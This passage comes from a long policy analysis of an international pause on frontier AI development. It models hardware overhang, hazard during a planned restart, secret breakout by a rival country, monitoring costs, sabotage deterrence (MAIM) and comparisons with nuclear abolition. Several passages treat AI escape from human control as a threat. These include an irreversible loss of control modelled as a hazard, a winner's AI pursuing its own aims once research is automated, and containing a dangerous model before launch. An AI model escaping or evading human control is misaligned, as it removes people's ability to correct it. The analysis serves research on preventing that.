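A full halt might fail gradually, however. The research ban is the hardest part to verify, so it would probably weaken first, while the chip limits still seemed to work. Governments might also agree to raise the production cap for commercial reasons. The treaty could then be only a partial halt for years, and by the time it collapsed, a larger overhang would have built up than its text suggested.

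The draft's withdrawal terms are meant to leave a departing country with even less. A government must give twelve months' notice, then surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, other governments could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack. Such threats might work against a small country, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is much less clear who would force the United States or China to hand over its chips.

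## Two models of a pause: planned restart and secret breakout

The estimates so far measure how much progress would build up during a halt, but not how dangerous its release would be. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published two papers in November 2026 that use the same model to study that danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* covers a pause that ends on schedule, and a companion paper covers an agreement that one side secretly breaks.

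### How the model works

The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. A capability index, *F*, runs from 0 at the first point to 1 at the second. Without a pause, the leading developers take 18 months to go from 0 to 1.

Their compute, *K*, doubles every six months whatever else they do. They divide it among customers, capability research and safety research. If *x* is the share for capability research, capability grows at the rate:

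d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) · √(*xK*)

Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the speed. φ(*F*) is the productivity of research with models of capability *F*, and it rises tenfold over the period because better models are better at AI research. Progress therefore starts slowly and ends very fast, with developers covering the second half of the distance in the last three months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which makes all later models less dangerous. The danger of an irreversible loss of human control, per month, is:

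λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) · d*F*/d*t*] · e^(−*S*)

The first term, state hazard, is the danger of keeping a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. The second, step hazard, is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards. A month of safety research at its usual 5 percent share of compute cuts all later danger by 8.3 percent. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

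Almost none of these inputs were measured. The 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe without a pause, and the estimate that strict regulation would cut that risk to about 40 percent are all judgments by the AI Futures Project. The model derives the value of safety research from the last of these. Gan assumes the square root, the tenfold gain, the doubling time, an even split between state and step hazard, and a steep rise in danger that puts three quarters of it in the second half of the capability range. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that AI researchers surveyed put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, not 75. Recent chip sales also imply that compute doubles about every nine months rather than every six. The model is better at showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk than at predicting dates.

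### A pause that ends on schedule

Suppose first that safety research achieves nothing and that developers pause for a year at the start. They take no new steps during that year, so they add no step hazard, but the existing model stays in use. Its state hazard is low, about 0.00235 a month, which adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard over the year.

When they restart, they have four times as much compute as a year earlier, so research at first runs twice as fast as it otherwise would have at that capability level. They finish in about 11 months instead of 18 and spend less time with each dangerous model, which lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.201. They still take the same steps, so the total step hazard doesn't change. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent.

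In this case the hardware overhang makes the pause safer, the opposite of what Belrose predicted. One reason is that in this model, danger is no longer counted once AI surpasses the best experts, on the assumption that such an AI, if still under control, could help align its successors. Reaching that point sooner is therefore a benefit in itself. If the last AI system stayed dangerous for years, reaching it sooner would help much less.

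A late pause has the opposite effect, because a much more dangerous model stays in use while developers wait. The table shows the results of the same equations for a one-year pause with four different start dates.

| Pause begins | Hazard added while waiting | Hazard saved afterwards | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Month 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 70% |
| Month 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 75% |
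| Month 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 83% |

The two effects balance at month 12.8. By then, capability has risen only about a third of the way, but the model in use is already almost ten times as dangerous per month as the first. If the period lasts 36 months instead of 18, they balance at month 30.

A pause can start later and still lower the risk if developers do useful safety research during it. In a simpler version of the model, where developers resume at their old pace, a pause with the usual amount of safety research lowers the risk if it starts before month 15.9. If developers also move their capability researchers' compute to safety, the limit is month 16.7. In both cases, the first months are worth most because what people learn then protects every later model.

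### If speed itself is dangerous

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) separates the same two kinds of danger for technology as a whole. If each level of technology carries a certain danger per year, the total danger is the sum of each level's yearly danger multiplied by the years spent there. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each level, so it lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. If growth stopped for good while some danger remained, a catastrophe would eventually occur.

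The other kind, which they call transition risk, comes from change itself. If every new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases the total, according to a passage from a newer version of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). The safest growth rate is then limited but still above zero, as long as existing technology poses any danger. This rate "may easily be high", according to the abstract of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025).

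This is a clearer argument against halting all technology than for pausing AI, but it doesn't rule out a pause in AI. The result about faster growth holds when every technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. Pausing AI while defences against it improve would be similarly selective.

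Belrose's case for gradual progress gives good reason to think that, in AI, danger rises faster than speed. Gan's model leaves this out. The right-hand column below adds it by making step hazard per month rise with the square of speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the hazard instead of doubling it. Both columns start from a 75 percent risk without a pause, and every pause begins in month 0.

| Pause | Danger proportional to speed | Danger proportional to speed squared |
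|---|---|---|
| One year, safety research achieves nothing | 70% | 78% |
| One year, usual safety research | 52% | 59% |
| Three years, safety research achieves nothing | 62% | 95% |
| Three years, usual safety research | 14% | 34% |

After three years, developers would restart with 64 times as much compute. Research would at first run eight times as fast as normal, and 18 months of progress would take less than four months. If people had learned nothing about safety by then and danger rose with the square of speed, the pause would be a disaster. This is close to the case Belrose had in mind.

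Neither condition alone makes the three-year pause harmful. The pause more than halves the risk even in the right-hand column if the usual safety research continues, and it still helps without any safety research if danger is only proportional to speed. A one-year pause with no useful safety research breaks even if doubling the pace roughly triples the monthly step hazard, and nobody knows whether the real increase is larger or smaller than that.

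A planned restart also gives governments a way to avoid the speed-up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that a developer whose compute is growing can follow its old schedule with a smaller share of that compute. After a one-year pause, an eighth of its compute would do the work that used to take half. In the paper's model, the risk is 15 percent if the developer moves its research compute to safety during the pause and then keeps to the old pace. Progress is never faster than it would have been without the pause, so this result doesn't depend on how danger varies with speed.

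The drawback is that every advance reaches customers a year late. Governments would also have to enforce the limit after the pause officially ended, when companies would have seven-eighths of their chips available for other work and strong reasons to put more of them into research. If the agreement collapsed, governments would have no such control.

### Waiting for the models that matter

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a late pause is often better than an early one. Until AI is as capable as people, safety researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it is, they can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. The best pause in this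 model usually begins when such a system is ready and lasts for months or a few years. In some cases, Bostrom thinks developers should hurry to reach that point.

Bostrom differs from Gan partly in his goal, which is to maximise the length and quality of life of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes superintelligence could cure ageing, so a delay could mean more deaths even when nothing goes wrong. Gan compares early and late pauses only by the probability of catastrophe.

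Bostrom and Gan also disagree about how dangerous a finished AI is while people study it. In Bostrom's main model, developers keep the AI in a restricted environment until launch, and it causes a catastrophe only if it fails at launch. In Gan's scenario, the final AI has a state hazard of about 0.6 a month, so keeping it for one month carries a 45 percent risk of catastrophe. A late pause makes very little sense unless developers can reliably contain the AI.

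*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests some of Bostrom's assumptions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If instead half of what people learn early on stops being useful as models change, the best time to start is month 2, which is barely better than starting at once. If both are true, the best time is month 9, and a one-year pause starting then leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for one that starts immediately. On these figures, waiting for better models can reduce the risk, but only slightly.

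Bostrom includes an overhang in a long list of ways a pause could go wrong, without saying how likely any of them is. He also says that a pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. Gan, who prefers early pauses, leaves out this political risk. Bostrom adds that an international pause might tempt some countries to cheat.

### A shrinking response window

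Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines that temptation by adding a second country, which starts six months behind the leader. The follower's capability, *F*_B, grows in two ways:

d*F*_B/d*t* = own research + δ · (*F* − *F*_B)

The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve. The second term is copying, which closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. Copying provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, though this figure is derived from other guesses, not measured. Gan chose it to fit the AI Futures Project's view that a rival four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

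Catching up takes twice as long as the six-month lag because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. It has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research, which would run at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same date and capability.

Suppose both countries agree to stop capability research for three years but keep adding chips. The visible gap between their best models stays the same. But the later in the pause a follower secretly resumes research, the more compute it has.

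| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

The follower's research capacity doubles every year, but copying gets no faster, so its catch-up time falls by less than half each year. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a violation would be in time at the start of the pause. A year later they would be more than a month too late, even if they were still as good at their job and neither country had openly improved its models.

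Comparing the two countries' best models would therefore not reveal the change. Similarly, when Iran's centrifuges improved, Iran still had to do the same amount of enrichment to produce a bomb's worth of uranium, but it could do it faster.

### When monitoring stops being worth its price

Gan gives each outcome a value to find out how long an agreement could last. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally unless one breaks out unopposed. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90 percent if both pause, 80 percent if only one advances and 60 percent if both do.

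| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and nobody responds | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do better still by cheating successfully. Monitoring has to remove that temptation. Let *m* be its intensity, measured as the average number of times a month that it would expose a secret programme, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If the cheat is caught, the other country restarts and both end up in a race. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

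e^(−*mw*) · 3.2 + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) · 1.0 ≤ 2.5

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so a shorter window needs more intense monitoring.

The monitoring costs each country 27*m*. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the follower could catch up faster than this, the monitoring needed to deter it would cost more than the agreement is worth. Its catch-up time reaches 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause.

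Gan concedes that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and the cost of monitoring is equally arbitrary. The precise date is therefore only an example. The trend is more reliable, because the window must shrink towards zero as long as the follower's compute keeps growing.

Monitoring that deters cheating may still be much weaker than a government would like. With these values, a 32 percent chance of exposing a breakout in time is enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent would require six times as much monitoring, and the burden of that monitoring would be more than three times the agreement's whole value to either side. A cautious government might refuse to sign on those terms, whatever the incentives.

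### What moves the date

The agreement can last much longer or never begin, depending on which input changes.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never begins |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
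| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of control after a race | 10.8 |
| The follower copies half as much and does more of its own research | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never begins |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8. The example doesn't cover later months, because the scheduled restart would then come before a cheater could catch up.

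Shared safety research makes the pause itself more valuable. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement required the follower to match the leader's rate, the risk during and after a three-year pause would fall by about a third. Both countries would then lose more by wrecking the agreement and would pay more to protect it. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, which adds more than half a year. The benefit disappears if the extra inspection raises monitoring costs by more than 27 percent.

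An agreement is harder to keep when the rivals have similar amounts of compute. A follower that depends on copying slows down as it approaches the leader, but one with plenty of its own chips doesn't. With as much compute as the leader, it would make up a six-month lag in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Such an agreement could begin if monitoring cost half as much. The added difficulty is a problem for Plan A, which would spread compute more evenly among countries and includes a five-year pause.

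Two countries at exactly the same level have no gap to close, so either would be ahead on the first day of a secret programme. How long the agreement lasts then depends on how big a lead would leave the other unable to respond. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement never begins, and if it takes a twelve-month lead, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

Slower growth in compute would help in every case. For two equal countries, Gan's formula gives 12.4 months if compute grows fourfold a year, but 17.2 if it grows 2.5-fold, as recent chip sales suggest. If governments stopped the growth, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow, compute would no longer shorten the window, though better methods still could. These benefits are a strong reason to include chips in any pause meant to last several years, even if the overhang would do no harm after a planned restart.

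### Would the breakout achieve anything?

The example counts a follower as the winner once it overtakes the leader's frozen models, but in the full model that lead is temporary. Even if the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader does nothing for the whole 36 months, the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. After the follower passes the old frontier, it has nobody to copy and its own research is slow, while the leader restarts on schedule with much more compute.

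Gan acknowledges that the follower's breakout would not decide the outcome if all that mattered was who finished first. The calculation applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use its stronger AI against its rival before either finished. That seems possible for a country with a clear lead in cyberattack or weapons design, but a follower ahead by a few weeks' progress might gain nothing it could use. The leader would be less certain to recover if the rivals were closer, so the warning about equal countries is more worrying than the main example.

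The leader also might not respond. Restarting means joining a race, which carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in the example and, in the full model, an 80 percent risk if it begins at the start of the pause. A government that believed this would rather let its rival advance alone than make things worse, and the rival would know it. The race becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable only after about six months of safety research. By then the window is already shrinking, and the agreement is worth keeping only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

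If the risk from AI is lower, the threat to restart is believable from the beginning, but both countries have less reason to pay for monitoring. If development at full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the agreement lasts barely more than a day. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts about five months. Even when the agreement is worth keeping, the countries may still race, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating too.

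### Setting the limit by breakout time

A proposal circulated in September 2026, before a planned meeting of the American and Chinese presidents, follows the example of the 2015 Iran agreement by setting a limit that leaves time to respond. Governments would judge a model by how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from it to a dangerous one, rather than by whether it was already dangerous. They would permit only models from which this would take at least two or three years. The proposal defines a dangerous model as one that can improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons.

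Its main reason is that AI progress compounds. People can use a strong AI model to build a stronger one, whereas having half of the uranium needed for a bomb does not help them enrich the rest. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous AI capability should therefore take less time than the fifth before it.

The contrast is correct, but the two cases look more alike from outside than it suggests. Enrichment also has a short final stage, since uranium at 20 percent has already undergone more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. In both cases, a limit that sounds far from the danger may be only weeks or months from it. But enriched uranium only reduces the work that remains, while a better model also helps its owners do that work faster.

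Gan's equations suggest how strict an AI limit would have to be. If compute stayed at its starting level, going from *F* = 0 to *F* = 1 would take about 32 months, with the first half taking 24 months and the second less than eight. A rule that stopped developers at *F* = 0.5 would leave a breakout time of under eight months. To make the breakout time two years, governments would have to stop developers at about *F* = 0.1.

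They could also limit chips. According to the proposal, a weaker permitted model with twice the chips might give the same breakout time as a stronger one with half as many. In Gan's model, halving a team's chips slows its research by only about 30 percent, which lengthens breakout time by about 40 percent. A hidden team with a hundredth of the leader's compute would work at a tenth of the leader's speed. Keeping chips out of secret sites would therefore help far more than trimming everyone's legal supply.

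The proposal's author thought in September that AI might be only one or two years from improving itself without human help. If so, the strongest existing models would already be over the limit, and the proposal calls for their owners to destroy them. Destroying them would be very unpopular with the people and businesses that use them, and would gain little time on its own. Open-weight models, which the proposal estimates are only six to eight months behind, would remain available. The companies would also keep their training methods and data, and with enough chips they could train replacements within months.

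A fixed limit would not keep breakout time constant either. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows that more chips shorten it even if the permitted models stay the same. The proposal partly allows for this, since the authorities could lower the permitted capability or allow each company fewer chips if somebody leaked a better method or released a model above the limit. But they would need to do so repeatedly, and every cut would take away something people were already using.

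The hardest part would be working out the breakout time. Inspectors could calculate Iran's from the number of centrifuges, the stock of uranium and a formula that both sides accepted. AI has no such formula. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites forecasts by the AI Futures Project for the period that Gan assumes will last 18 months. Their medians range from 9 to 18 months, but one forecast gives a 10% chance of more than 3.6 years, and another gives a 10% chance of more than 15.5 years. The proposal is to aim for three years in the hope of getting at least one, which is sensible if safety is the only concern. A government that wanted looser limits could choose a slower forecast and argue that breakout would already take decades.

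## Where a jump after an AI pause is more dangerous than nuclear breakout, and where less

Breakout time is the answer to only one of the six questions about a halt. The table lists the answers to all six for three nuclear cases and four AI cases.

| Halt | What it preserves | Grows or decays | Time to convert | Who holds it | What finishing first wins | Can others notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
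| Nuclear abolition | Fissile metal, perhaps finished cores, published physics | Metal lasts; tritium and skills fade within decades | Weeks with hidden cores and a practised team, otherwise months or years | Former nuclear states | A monopoly until a rival rebuilds | A team in training is visible, a hidden core is not |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Laboratories, factories, whole arsenals | Designs improved a little; American test sites ran down | About two months for the Soviet Union, eight for large American tests | The existing nuclear powers | Better test data | Explosions, yes; preparations, only days ahead |
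| Iran agreement, 2015 | Centrifuges, some uranium, know-how | Uranium and centrifuges held steady until 2019, then grew | A year for one bomb's uranium in 2015, twelve days by 2023 | One state | A first bomb, against armed rivals | Yes at first, much less now |
| Pause on large training runs | Chips, factories, research, existing models | Chips grow about 16-fold in three years, and methods improve | Perhaps six months to a much larger model | A few companies, mostly American | A lead of some months | Large runs, yes; small experiments, hardly |
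| Chip export controls | Researchers, older and rented chips, published methods | Methods and chips both grow | No sudden end; a lag of about seven months | Chinese developers | Parity | Released models, yes; smuggled chips, often not |
| Plan A | Chips and a public list of banned methods | Chips grow 10,000-fold in ten years | Weeks in 2033, days or hours by 2040 | The US, China and a growing number of others | Superintelligence, perhaps for good | Audits may take longer than the breakout |
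| Draft treaty on chips and research | Registered chips, existing models | Chips hold steady if governments cap output; skills fade slowly | Months, to release less than a year of stored progress | Chip owners, mostly American | Little at first | Large sites, yes; a few researchers, no |

In the test moratorium and the Iranian case, other countries kept their nuclear arsenals throughout, so ending the limit could not give anyone a monopoly. Both cases are good evidence of how fast people can use stored know-how, but we can learn little from them about a race that starts from zero. The AI evidence has a similar gap, because export controls are the only one of the four AI halts that governments have tried, and they never stopped the leading developers.

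### What a failed halt should be compared with

If abolition failed and several countries rearmed, the world would return roughly to the armed peace that Schelling defended, so nearly all the added danger would come from the race to rearm. AI developers would have no similarly safe state to return to after a pause. Without the pause, they would reach the same levels of capability anyway, and sooner. A jump therefore counts against a pause only if it is more dangerous than the progress it replaced.

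Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe without a halt, *b* the risk if the halt holds, *c* the risk if it collapses, and *p* the chance that it collapses. The halt lowers the overall risk as long as:

*c* < *a* + (*a* − *b*)(1 − *p*)/*p*

If a halt is as likely to collapse as to hold, it reduces overall risk only if a collapse would add less risk than a successful halt would remove. The table applies this to four sets of beliefs. The 2 and 5 percent figures are only illustrations. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, and the table uses 10. The 75 and 40 percent figures are the AI Futures Project's judgments.

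| Belief | Risk without a halt | Risk if the halt holds | Highest acceptable risk after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence is very safe | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Deterrence fails 1% of the time each year, over a century | 63% | 0% | Any |
| Steady AI progress is fairly safe | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Steady AI progress is very dangerous | 75% | 40% | Any |

Schelling's objection is strong if deterrence is very safe, because even a small chance of nuclear war during rearmament would then outweigh the benefit of abolition. But we can't conclude from the historical record that deterrence is very safe. Even if the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, there would be a 55 percent chance of going sixty years without one.

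The same reasoning limits the overhang argument. The argument is strongest for people who think steady AI progress is fairly safe, as Belrose does, and they have the least reason to want a pause. Someone who expects steady progress to end in catastrophe can accept a dangerous jump in exchange for a chance to avoid that catastrophe.

### What the first to finish would win

The first country to rebuild a few nuclear weapons could threaten a rival's cities and bomb the rival's weapons plants. The threat would weaken once the rival had bombs of its own. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it did not prevent the Soviet bomb or gain control of the Soviet Union.

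A lead in AI could widen by itself, because a stronger model helps its owner build the next one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn of a "strategic monopoly". One might arise, according to Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), if a single country had access to superhuman AI scientists. That country could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps including defences that cancel nuclear deterrence. Critics replied that the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country whose AI systems fully took over AI research could turn those months into a lead that nobody could close.

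Michael Mazarr, who edited the 1997 book on virtual nuclear arsenals, doubts that any single moment will decide the winner. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects many small steps that arrive at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would still have to make things. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute adds that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb a technology often matters more than inventing it.

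The seven-month Chinese lag seems to support Mazarr's view more for an open race than for a secret one. It shows how quickly followers catch up, but Chinese developers learn from models that American companies sell and methods those companies publish. A secret project would offer rivals neither, so its lead might last longer.

With the other values in Gan's example unchanged, a country gains more from breaking out unanswered than from a joint pause only if it values control over the future more than twice as much as survival alone. Gan assumes four times as much. If a lead would bring only modest advantages, as Mazarr expects, neither country would be tempted to cheat, even without monitoring.

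The winner might also lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think this could plausibly happen if AI research were fully automated, because people would barely supervise it. Nuclear weapons carry no similar risk, since a bomb can go off by accident but cannot pursue its own aims. In Gan's example, even a breakout that rivals don't respond to stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 34 percent. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

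This restraint depends on leaders believing in the danger, and a successful pause would gradually weaken that restraint. Suppose safety research cut the risk that a breakout carries from 40 to 20 percent. In the same example, the value of breaking out would rise from 2.2 to 3.2, while keeping the pause would be worth at most 2.8, even if the research had removed all risk from it. Monitoring would therefore have to become stricter as safety research progressed, because safer AI would be more tempting to build first.

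What the winner can do also matters to everyone else. In Gan's model, a two-year joint pause leaves a 7 percent risk of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere, for instance by stopping other projects. If the second country carries on with its own project, the risk is 79 percent. The power to stop every other project would make a pause much safer, but it is also a large part of what tempts governments to cheat.

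### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence that they think may soon exist, with or without a treaty, and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect governments to threaten to sabotage any rival that gets close to an AI monopoly. A government could secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. If every government expected this, none would try for a monopoly. The same threat could deter a breakout during a pause.

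MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two differ in timing. Nuclear deterrence has been fairly stable because each side could strike back after an attack, so neither had to fire first. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival finishes it. Mazarr therefore argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful. A government that waits for better evidence may lose its chance to act, as might a disarmed country that waits while its neighbour rebuilds nuclear weapons.

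*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja think both sides can disrupt AI projects now. Large data centres cost billions and give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

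*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it, because developers could return to a copy of the model saved before the attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, sabotage by both sides slowed AI development but never halted it. A government that expected permanent dominance would probably accept a few months' delay. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz also questions what those months would achieve.

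Sabotage would achieve more during a pause than during a race. A country that has paused can use the delay to restart its research, while both sides in a race are already going as fast as they can. Sabotage could therefore provide enough time to respond if the time available was only slightly too short and somebody had noticed the breakout.

Noticing a jump may be the harder condition to meet. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was building superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a new training method and do nothing. The success of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 surprised senior officials in two administrations.

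Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between full automation of AI research and superintelligence, and that this is enough time to act. That may be true with mid-2020s chips. But if chips accumulated for ten years under Plan A, the same process might take days, so the threat of sabotage would be least effective when the overhang was largest.

Governments could also make sabotage harder. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities so that nobody is tempted to attack them, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects could withstand everything short of missiles, deterrence would rest on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Hidden and scattered chips would also be much harder for inspectors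 to count, so resilience would undermine a pause, though it may suit governments that have given up on one.

The risk of war also depends on what leaders expect advanced AI to bring. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that preventive attacks are most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk rises further if they expect these changes to come quickly and the first country's advantage to last.

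MIRI suggests acting much earlier, when advanced chips are produced or gathered in large data centres. This would resemble the 2015 Iran agreement, which focused on the production of fissile material because outsiders could monitor it. Acting earlier is the most convincing fix for MAIM because it could leave months to respond instead of days. However, governments would have to threaten force over factories and data centres that mostly serve ordinary customers, which many would find hard to justify.

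### What grows, who holds it and what others can see

The ageing of existing chips does little to offset the growth in their number. The small number of suppliers matters more, because governments could slow that growth by controlling a few factories. But they could not recover every chip already in use, just as they could not recover plutonium that a country had already hidden.

A jump in AI would be faster and harder to recognise than nuclear breakout because the chips it requires are already in everyday use. A data centre can switch from serving customers to AI research without any visible change, while a warhead assembly hall has one obvious purpose. Commercial use also gives companies a reason to keep adding chips during a pause. After nuclear abolition, nobody could make money by quietly enlarging the stock of bomb parts.

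The risk that someone breaks an agreement grows with the number of holders. If each holder has a 2 percent chance a year of breaking it, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is 33 percent with two holders and 87 percent with ten. Small holders are less dangerous in AI than in the nuclear case, because a project with few chips works slowly, while a small country with ten bombs could threaten a large one. Plan A would weaken this protection by giving more countries enough chips to pose a threat.

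A large data centre would be much easier for inspectors to find than a lump of plutonium in a well. But the moment of success might be harder to detect in AI. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute, some senior officials still doubted the result until they saw more evidence. An AI system is unlikely to leave any such trace when it first begins to improve itself.

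Seeing a rival's inputs is more useful than seeing its success, because a warning that comes after the rival has finished leaves no time to stop it. An AI breakout is less dangerous in this respect, as long as it requires very many chips. Better methods reduce that number every year, which is why the draft treaty would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits. Some are meant to detect secret projects, while others monitor known organisations or the use of declared chips.

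But verification requires more than counting chips. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of the START arms treaty, which separated collecting information from judging whether a violation mattered and having a countermeasure ready in time. In AI, judging whether a violation matters may be the weakest part, because experts often disagree about what is dangerous.

### Verdict on a planned restart

A planned restart is less dangerous than nuclear breakout. Everybody knows the date, so nobody can get ahead by surprise, and governments can hold developers to their old pace by limiting them to a smaller share of their chips. People can also use the pause to make the next models safer. Nuclear scientists similarly used the test moratorium to make bombs less likely to explode by accident, but this gave no protection against deliberate use.

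The verdict depends on the assumption that what researchers learn during the pause will still work on much stronger models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a government that promises to keep the risk below about 5 percent a month and to delay progress by no more than a year. It finds that no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as its model assumes. The paper's practical plan, which puts all compute into safety for a year and then follows the old pace of development, needs safety research to be at least 69 percent as productive.

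If half of the early lessons stopped applying as models improved, even the full assumed productivity would not be enough for that plan. Nobody has measured what share of the lessons actually stops applying. Even if safety research achieved nothing, the pause would be little more than a delay unless governments then let developers rush ahead, as Belrose feared.

### Verdict on an open collapse

If an AI pause collapsed openly after years of chip growth, the race that followed could be much more dangerous than a race to rebuild nuclear weapons. The nuclear race would probably slow once two rivals each had a few bombs that could survive an attack, because more bombs would add little. An AI race has no similar stopping point before superintelligence, and each advance could speed up the next. If governments had frozen both chips and research, however, the pause would have stored up less than a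 year of progress. Nuclear rearmament would then probably be more dangerous, because it would threaten cities within weeks or months.

On Davidson's figures, if Plan A collapsed in 2033, governments would have about two weeks to negotiate, or perhaps a month if slow experiments held researchers back. This assumes that extra chips make AI research much faster.

How hard the rivals would have to race also depends on how evenly matched they were. In Gan's model, a leader with far more research capacity than its follower can stay ahead by giving less than 1 percent of its compute to capability research, compared with the usual 50 percent it would need against an equal rival. A leader with a large advantage could therefore respond to an open collapse of the pause without racing at full speed, if it trusted its estimate of the rival's strength.

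### Verdict on a secret breakout

Early in a pause, a secret AI breakout is less dangerous than a secret nuclear one. A government with hidden bomb cores and a practised team might have usable bombs within weeks. A country that was behind in AI would need a large hidden supply of chips and, in Gan's example, a year to catch up. Its secret lead might also disappear once the other side restarted, whereas a hidden bomb keeps its value.

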